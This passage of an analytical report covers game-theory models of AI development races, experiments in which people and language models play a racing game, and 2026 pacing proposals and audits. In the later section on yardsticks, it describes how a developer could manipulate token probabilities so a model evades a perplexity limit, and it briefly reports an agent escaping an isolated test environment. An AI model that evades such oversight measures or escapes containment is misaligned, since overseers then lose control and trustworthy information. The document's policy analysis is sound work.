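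Adding developers widens the dilemma zone, because a single racer can beat all the safe ones. With five developers, safe play spreads only if the risk is above 94 per cent, although the risk above which they would all do better by playing safe is still 33 per cent.

In a very long race, racing may fail to spread even when all developers would be better off racing. If the race takes a million steps, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care mainly about sales. With no detection, two safe developers get 1 each and two racers expect 2(1 − *r*) each, where *r* is the risk, so both do better by racing when the risk is below 50 per cent. But conditionally safe developers displace racers whenever the risk is above 25 per cent. At a risk of 40 per cent, developers therefore play safe and get 1 each, when racing would have given them an expected 1.2. A penalty for racing would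 make this outcome more likely and so reduce their welfare. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

That conclusion depends on an odd assumption in the payoff formulas, that a conditionally safe developer bears no risk of disaster when it races in reply to a racer, although it takes the same shortcuts. When Han and colleagues instead assume that a disaster harms the racer's rival just as much, the range in which developers are too careful disappears.

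The race to AGI presumably resembles the short race more than the long one, since the prize would dwarf several years of sales.

### Slowing a racer down

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) considers sanctions that reduce a racer's speed instead of its income. For example, a developer might refuse to work with a rival, or report its misconduct to the authorities or the press. The model adds a *punisher*, which always plays safe and slows down any rival that raced in the previous round. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher.

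Suppose first that both lose the same amount of speed. With *s* at 1.5, the model's formulas give these results for a large prize:

| Speed each side loses | Rounds until the racer wins | Risk above which punishers displace racers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 72% |
| 1 | 198 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 395 | 50% |
| 1.5 or more | Never | 33% |

(The printed formula multiplies two terms that it should divide, but its conclusion that the strongest sanction works best is correct.)

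A sanction can therefore work even if it harms the punisher as much as the racer. In ordinary social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the culprit. Here a racer that needs three times as long to win the prize earns much less per round, so fewer developers copy it. The strongest sanction prevents both sides from ever finishing, so the punisher gives up its own chance of winning to stop the rival. Simulated developers that imitate one another may do this, but a real company would have to justify the decision to its shareholders.

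Punishers also have trouble lasting. While nobody races, they earn exactly as much as developers that are always safe and never punish, so the non-punishers can gradually replace them by chance. Once few punishers are left, racers can invade. The population then cycles from racing to punishment to safety without punishment, and back to racing.

Sanctions that slow the racer a lot and the punisher only a little work better in the dilemma zone, but they can cause over-regulation when the risk is low. Suppose punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the racer's by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the racer at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize and averages about 72 per round against a racer. If the risk is 20 per cent, racers get only 61.6 against each other, so they start to copy the punisher. Eventually everybody is safe and gets 51, which is less than the 61.6 they got when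 everybody raced.

The model counts only the developers' welfare, so over-regulation here means a loss to them. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, racing raises each developer's average payoff from 51 to 61.6. Society would still be better off with safe play if outsiders also lost more than 53 per developer in a disaster, on the same scale, which is about 70 per cent of the 77 that the developer itself loses. The harm to outsiders from a dangerous technology seems likely to exceed that. The warning against over-regulation is much more convincing for products whose failures mainly hurt the company that made them.

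### Rewards for safe rivals

A developer can also reward a safe rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or lending it staff. In the model, a *rewarder* always plays safe and gives up some of its own speed to make a safe rival faster. Rewarders displace racers when:

*r* > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3*s*)

If a rewarder loses 1.5 and its rival gains 3, the limit falls from 78 to 44 per cent. If the rival gains no more than the rewarder loses, rewarding is no better than simply playing safe.

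Rewarders never last, because a safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any always does better. But they can be useful, since they displace racers before safe developers that give no rewards replace the rewarders. Han and colleagues find that sanctions reduce racing at least as much as rewards do, except when a reward lowers the giver's payoff a lot and raises the recipient's by much more.

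Rewards work better than sanctions when the risk is low, because they don't prevent beneficial racing. Rewarders are replaced by safe developers, which are then replaced by racers. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. Choosing rewards under uncertainty is reasonable if the worst outcome is a failed project. But if the unknown risk includes a catastrophe for everybody, a mistake in favour of racing could do far more harm than one in favour of caution.

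### Promises that developers choose to make

A regulator that knew the risk could punish racing only where it was harmful. Since it usually doesn't, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let developers decide whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before a race, each can offer to play safe throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both sides accept it, and only a developer that breaks it faces a sanction. The population contains five types:

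- developers that promise safety, keep their word and punish cheats
- developers that promise safety and keep their word, but leave punishment to others
- cheats that promise safety and race
- open racers that refuse to promise
- developers that refuse to promise but play safe anyway

The first two types race if the other side refuses to make an agreement, so an open racer can't leave them behind as it could a safe developer in the original game. Leaving aside the small cost of making an agreement, two developers that keep their promises get 51 each, while an open racer gets the racers' payoff against any rival that isn't always safe. At a 60 per cent risk that payoff is 30.8, so promise-keeping spreads. At a 20 per cent risk it is 61.6, so open racing spreads and nobody punishes it. Developers end up with the outcome that is better for them in both cases.

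An agreement works better here than a conditionally safe strategy because it reveals a racer before the first round instead of after it. Punishment is still necessary, since a cheat that meets a trusting partner gets a payoff of 61 at the same 60 per cent risk. When sanctions reduce the punisher's payoff as much as the cheat's, some cheats survive. An outside institution can also impose the sanctions, and Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations. The results are then similar, though weaker sanctions leave more racing in the dilemma zone.

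Leading AI companies could plausibly make such agreements, because there are few of them and each would notice if another refused. But under this scheme developers can opt out whenever racing is better for them, even if it is worse for everybody else. The scheme avoids over-regulation only by the developers' definition, so a government concerned about the public would still need a penalty that covers developers who made no promise.

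### Developers with unequal connections

So far, every developer has been equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in a network, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a grid where every developer has four neighbours, almost nothing changes. But in a *scale-free* network, where most developers have a few links and a few hubs have very many, racing becomes much less common in short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but doesn't disappear. The effect is stronger when a developer's neighbours also compete with one another.

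Hubs, the developers with the most links, tend to play safe in short races, and others copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs. When the risk is 50 per cent, this sharply reduces racing in the rest of the population. When it is 10 per cent, most of the others keep racing, which is better for them. In a long race, one permanently safe developer in a thousand, placed at the largest hub, is usually enough to make everybody play safe, even when they would all gain from taking risks.

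This might encourage a prominent company that hopes to set an example. But hubs are influential in the model largely because their payoffs are summed over many separate races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, the benefit of the network almost disappears. The leading AI companies also compete directly with one another, so they resemble the original population more than a network of hubs. The result seems more relevant to the many smaller firms that build products on a few companies' models.

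### Who pays the enforcer?

In these models, outside institutions punish racing automatically, but a real regulator may prefer to save the money that enforcement would cost. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds populations of users and regulators that, like the developers, copy more successful strategies. In the basic version, a regulator receives the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always does better by not enforcing them properly. Heavier fines for developers make no difference because nobody imposes them.

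A government could pay regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose enforcement costs 0.5, catching an unsafe developer brings a net reward of 1.5, and all users adopt AI. Enforcement is then worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once most have become safe, regulators stop looking, unsafe development returns, and the cycle repeats. *Both eyes open* (2023), an earlier paper on private regulators, compares such bounties with "vigilant incentives", where the government pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing at a company the regulator was responsible for. Vigilant incentives seem better suited to preventing rare disasters, because a regulator can earn its fee even when there is nobody to catch.

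Users can also discipline regulators by refusing to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad reputation. If a regulator's funding of 4 depends on adoption and enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains by enforcing as long as more than one user in eight follows this rule, even when every developer is safe. If enforcement costs 5, the funding can't cover it. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to test AI systems and help users tell good regulators from bad ones. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can act as a "soft" regulator by investigating developers.

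In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users decide how often to check a developer's work. Safe and widely used AI is a stable outcome when the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. User checks can make up for a smaller penalty. In one simulation, where safety costs 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1, developers still become safe if a check costs little. If a check costs 0.5, they alternate between safe and unsafe work, and if it costs 1, they become unsafe and users abandon the technology.

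Users have much less influence over a race to AGI, because they can refuse to buy a product but can't avoid being affected by a model that a company is still using internally. The regulator's pay then has to depend on something other than sales.

### A handful of companies

Imitation poorly describes how the leading AI companies make their largest decisions, because there are only a few of them and they can negotiate. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. Nobody yet knew whether pacing would benefit the companies, so the three were responding to an argument or to public pressure rather than copying a rival's visible success.

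Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's own model, an imitator can't foresee how its rivals will respond, and adopts a new strategy only by chance or after someone else has profited from it. It also needs many races to learn from, whereas the race to AGI may happen only once. If the winner can dominate its rivals, they will have no opportunity to copy it.

The models may also be too optimistic about how imitators respond to rare disasters. The simulated developers compare average payoffs, which already include the risk of disaster, while real companies see only what has happened so far. If racing ends in disaster 1 per cent of the time, 99 out of 100 racers look successful, and companies that copied them would race more than the models predict.

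The results also depend on how developers learn. Bashir and colleagues repeated their simulation with developers and users that learn by trial and error instead of by imitation. Developers then mostly stayed safe when a check cost 1 and abandoned safety only when it cost about 2. Among imitators, safety had already collapsed at a cost of 1. Precise thresholds from any one of these models therefore deserve little weight.

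Another difficulty is that a disaster in the race game mainly destroys the earnings of the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues report that their results for short races hardly change if the disaster hits the safe rival as well. But in the example that rival has only 0.6 to lose, because it has already lost the race. A catastrophe that killed people or destroyed the wider economy would do it far more damage, as the shared harm does in the RAND model.

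The models are more informative about the many decisions companies make by habit, such as how long to test a routine release or which safety standards to adopt. Companies make these choices often, can see what competitors do, and may well copy whoever seems to be prospering. A regulator could expect sanctions to spread good practice in these decisions even if not every company works out the consequences for itself, as long as careless companies no longer seem to do better than careful ones.

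## What people and language models do in race experiments

In the models in the earlier sections, developers race less when racing costs them more, whether they calculate the cost themselves or copy developers who have done well. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this by having people play a version of the evolutionary race game against one another for money. A much higher cost had little effect on how often they raced. Language models have since played the same game, and some responded to the cost far more strongly than people did.

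### The game people played

Each player played a company competing with one other player. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half. Players also earned points each round, with the same payoffs as in the main example of the evolutionary model. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

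From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further then won a prize of 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

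The setback works much like the expected penalty *k*. Suppose a player either races in every round or never races. Against a rival that always plays safe, racing brings an average of 121.6 points before any setback, compared with 59 for playing safe. Against a rival that always races, it brings 68 instead of 5.4. Racing therefore gains 62.6 points in both cases, and the expected loss from a setback has to outweigh that gain:

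| Maximum risk | Expected loss from racing against a safe rival | Expected loss from racing against a racer | Trust needed for caution | Unsafe choices people made after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | No amount is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 73 | 41 | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | 109 | 61 | 0.03 | 56% |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above about 51.5 per cent, and mutual racing is an equilibrium when it is below about 92.1 per cent. At 60 and 90 per cent both are equilibria, so the players are in a stag hunt. At 60 per cent a player has to be 68 per cent sure that its rival will be safe before safety is the better choice, while at 90 per cent it needs hardly any trust. If people choose between these two strategies and respond to payoffs, they should race much less at 90 per cent than at 60.

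### What the experiment was designed to test

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player raced.

Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, six of which contribute only one player.

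The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at the 60 per cent level and 56.4 per cent of the time at the 90 per cent level. With about 240 people in these two groups, a real fall of more than ten percentage points seems unlikely. People who preferred risky gambles didn't race noticeably more than people who preferred safe ones.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent after seeing that players weren't behaving as their model had predicted. This group raced 64 per cent of the time, which was significantly more than the others in a simple comparison but not in analyses that allowed for players' backgrounds. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the reported averages are clear.) The groups also played on different dates, and about 69 per cent of players in this group came from South Africa, compared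 with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

Taken at face value, these results mean that people respond only weakly to a penalty. Between the 10 and 60 per cent groups, the expected loss from racing throughout against a safe rival rose from 12 points to 73, but racing fell by only eight percentage points. A further 36-point rise in expected loss had no visible effect.

### Why a heavier penalty changed so little

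One reason may be that players could race in some rounds and play safe in others. Against a rival that always plays safe, a player can race once, take a lead of half a step, and play safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race, this earns 110.4 points if there is no setback. Because the player raced in only one of the nine rounds, the risk of a setback is 10 per cent even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for never racing.

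When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, the same move is worth about 103 points. Raising the maximum to 90 per cent therefore reduces the gain from racing once only from 44 points to 40, which does little to deter racing. This is why Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing safe is never an equilibrium once players can base their strategies on what their rival does.

A real penalty could have the same weakness. If a regulator fines developers in proportion to how often they break the rules, but a small lead is enough to win the whole prize, the fine for the first breach will be too small. In this game, the expected loss from a single Unsafe round would have to exceed 51 points to deter it. A regulator could fix this by raising the fine for the first breach instead of the maximum fine.

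But this can't be the whole explanation, because people raced in more than half of all rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a game with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibria involve racing. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival, so both players keep choosing the safe action. The theory therefore still predicts a large difference in behaviour between 60 and 90 per cent, which people didn't show.

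An evolutionary model with these four strategies reproduces the broad pattern, but only if payoffs have very little influence on which strategies players adopt. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing its strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it chose at random. The model does not explain why behaviour is so noisy.

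Low stakes may explain some of the noise. A hundred points were worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2, so a winner who suffered a setback lost only a few pounds. Each person also played only one race and learned the result at the end, so nobody could become more careful after a setback. A company facing a fine of billions would presumably hire people to calculate the risks.

The penalty also differed from a regulator's fine, which could apply to losers as well as winners. A player who finished behind kept all its earnings from sales, however recklessly it had raced, so a player who expected to lose had no reason to fear the risk. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment had no equivalent of the shared harm *c*. The results are decent evidence that people respond to an expected loss less precisely than the models assume, but they're a poor guide to how large a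 real penalty should be.

### What predicted racing instead

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to race if their rival had raced in the previous round. In one version of the analysis, the odds of racing were about 2.4 times as high, so a player who would otherwise race half the time would race about 70 per cent of the time.

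The size of this effect is uncertain. A statistical model of the type registered in advance, which allows for some pairs racing more than others, gives a smaller estimate that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Still, randomly paired strangers have no reason to resemble each other before they play, so some mutual influence seems likely.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to race. This result was only just significant when the analysis included the player's first choice, and not significant otherwise. But players who had just raced were slightly more likely to race again if they were ahead. The rules could also lead players who are behind to race more even if they don't fear losing, because racing carries no risk for a player who stays behind.

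If racing does spread by retaliation, a penalty that stops one developer from racing also removes a reason for its rivals to race, which would make penalties more valuable than their direct effect suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude instead that policy should concentrate on reducing competitive pressure rather than only on individual risk. They may be right, but every player in their experiment faced a rival under the same rules. Without a group that played alone or under weaker competition, they couldn't measure how much of the racing was due to competition rather than the higher earnings from Unsafe rounds.

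### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The main comparison covers seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself. A prompt described the state of the race, the model chose Safe or Unsafe, and a program calculated the results.

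Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano raced 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56, while the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The models also differed in how they responded to the penalty:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
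|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, as one would expect of players who consider possible losses. They still raced more than half the time at the highest risk. The two GPT models showed no steady response to the risk. Each percentage for a model comes from only ten races, so small differences mean little.

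Claude Opus 5 came closest to textbook behaviour. It raced in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and hardly ever when it was 90 per cent. Its overall rate was 33 per cent, so it must have mostly played safe at 60 per cent too. If players can only race throughout or never race, this is the best pattern for two players who trust each other, because mutual safety is an equilibrium at 60 and 90 per cent but not at 10. Two copies of one model may also have more reason to trust each other than two strangers do, because they tend to make the same choice.

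### What "extreme policies" means

The phrase "extreme policies" in the study's full title means that each model tends to behave in a narrow and predictable way, often close to always safe or always unsafe, while people vary widely. It does not mean that the models were unusually dangerous. A computer sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Two patterns, both starting with a round in which both players are safe, covered every race by Claude Opus 5 and 93 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet 5. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's play.

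GPT-5.4-nano is the main exception. More than half of its races fitted none of the patterns. Its average amount of racing was almost the same as people's, but it seems to have reached that average differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the program's predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. A government that used GPT-5.4-nano to simulate a race could get a realistic amount of racing and still be badly wrong about how companies would respond to a rival's defection.

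Instructions often mattered more than the penalty. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from most cautious to boldest. Models given the boldest attitude raced more than those given the most cautious, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. The difference was 98 points for GPT-5.4-nano, whose behaviour had shifted by no more than eight points when the maximum risk changed. Among people, attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambles, made almost no difference. The models received an instruction and the people did not, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that a penalty might do little to restrain an AI agent whose owner has told it to take risks.

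Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano raced 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither shows the steady increase in racing that one might expect from theoretical models in which more competitors make safety harder to sustain. But the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these runs can't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

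The models may not even have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly for only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a round would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. Its choices also depended on the story in the prompt. When the prompt described a technology race, it never raced at any level of risk, but in other stories with identical rules it raced up to about a third of the time.

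Larger models would probably do better on these questions, and Claude Opus 5's sharp response to the risk suggests that it identified at least the main incentive. For the others, it is hard to tell whether they gave the penalty no weight or couldn't calculate it. The study is therefore better evidence about the limits of using language models as stand-ins for people than about how well penalties work.

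### Intelligence Rising

Neither experiment let players negotiate, make promises or hide what they were doing. Intelligence Rising, a role-play game that researchers ran from 2020 to 2024, gave players much more room to do these things. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play, representing governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

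Races and international agreements both recurred in these games, and the agreements were often hard to sustain. Axios also reported that teams playing companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in private. If real companies behave like this, a government that relies on what they say will overestimate their caution, and penalties based on those statements will miss defections.

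The share of games that ended in a race is not a reliable estimate of the probability of a real one. The designers decide how quickly the technology advances and how likely a disaster is, so the results partly reflect their beliefs. The players don't lose money or face danger if they choose badly. They also know roughly when the session will finish, which gives them a reason to break agreements near the end, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

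*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which introduced the game, made the more modest claim that role-play can illuminate plausible futures, identify critical decisions, educate people and expose gaps in research. By that standard, the games seem useful. If an agreement collapses during a game because nobody could check a rival's data centre, the players have found a problem that a payoff table might leave out, even if nobody can say how likely it is.

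Other organisations have run similar exercises. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a sudden crisis for the United States. These exercises are mainly about how one government should prepare, so they provide less evidence than Intelligence Rising about whether rivals would keep an agreement.

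## Detecting and punishing defection in practice

In the race experiments, the rules defined which choices were unsafe, and a program applied the penalty. Real AI companies spent much of 2026 calling for a slower pace, but by early December they had not agreed on what would count as defection.

### From a petition to a proposed limit

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026). The blogger and programmer Willison (2026) soon put the number at 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, so the petition created no agreement from which a company could defect.

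In early September, the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

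*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four largest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning, warning that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

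Commentators have compared the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) did so in July, because no company could risk slowing down alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

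Taken literally, that describes a stag hunt, since an assurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. But Martin also pointed to a temptation that assurances wouldn't remove. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. (Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would delay its own sale because of safety concerns.)

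Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. This was Amodei's clearest commitment, and a breach would be easy to recognise because a company either lets the evaluators in or does not. He also hoped for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which are much harder to define.

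### Choosing a yardstick

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested a measure that developers could share. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(loss)

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Models predict tokens, which can be parts of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers reduce perplexity mostly in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text.

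Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. He also published OpenAI's scores, although this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal therefore partly defines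 defection but includes no way to detect or penalise it.

OpenAI already seems to have put itself at some disadvantage by being cautious. It reported pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss useful for research but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

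OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models as equals. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that such a limit would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Caputo raised a similar concern in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) about laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

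A company could also make a model look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite. That trick would be obvious, but a company might try a subtler one. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 10 learns to give one word in every hundred a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. Its perplexity rises to about 12, although it may be almost as useful as before.

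Competent auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. But Larsen and colleagues expect some cases to be unclear, because a company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict. Auditors would then risk accusing honest companies, and these false alarms raise the penalty needed to deter defection.

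A limit can also make defection more tempting over time. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped their company from using. If the company later broke the limit, it could apply them all at once and quickly make up the lost progress. Anyone who stole the methods could use them too. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap on perplexity would help if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, but they would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

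The main alternative is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. This requires a decision about which work counts towards the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than overlook work that speeds up AI. They say the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they want to leave room for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models.

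Limits on computing power can miss progress that comes from using that power more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who thinks such efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration. A limit on perplexity would catch some of those gains, while a limit on computing power would catch most reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to use both, since a company under only one limit could keep racing by the other route.

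### What outside evaluators can see

METR had unusually close access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

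METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public cannot check most of the reasoning because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

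Inspections pose a dilemma because evidence that one company is racing may help the others to race. But a pacing agreement might need less evidence, since a trusted evaluator could confirm that a company had kept within its limit without revealing how its models work. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, which makes such a verdict easier to trust. A court would probably want more evidence before imposing a large fine.

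The assessment also showed why companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own conduct. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

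Even evaluators with good access can't measure the pace of progress precisely. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If an agreement had limited companies to 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have been in breach by METR's main estimate but within the limit by some of the others.

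Anthropic could also refuse requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

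None of this suggests that Anthropic was hiding a breach, and it was more open than companies usually are. But if inspection depends on consent, the detection rate will be lowest for the companies with the most to hide. One remedy would be for all the leading developers to promise the same access and treat a refusal as a breach in itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz suggests another remedy, a congressional subpoena for the full assessment and whatever else Anthropic knows.

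### Counting computing power

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how auditors could check the split that METR did not get to examine. Each company would log every job its chips ran, with the hours used, the person or program responsible, and the code, data or model involved. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that does not. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about thirty randomly chosen projects that it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would verify the results.

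In one illustration, pacing reduces the share of computing power that a company devotes to capabilities research from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. The company uses most of the other 80 per cent to serve customers, so it would not have to leave expensive chips idle.

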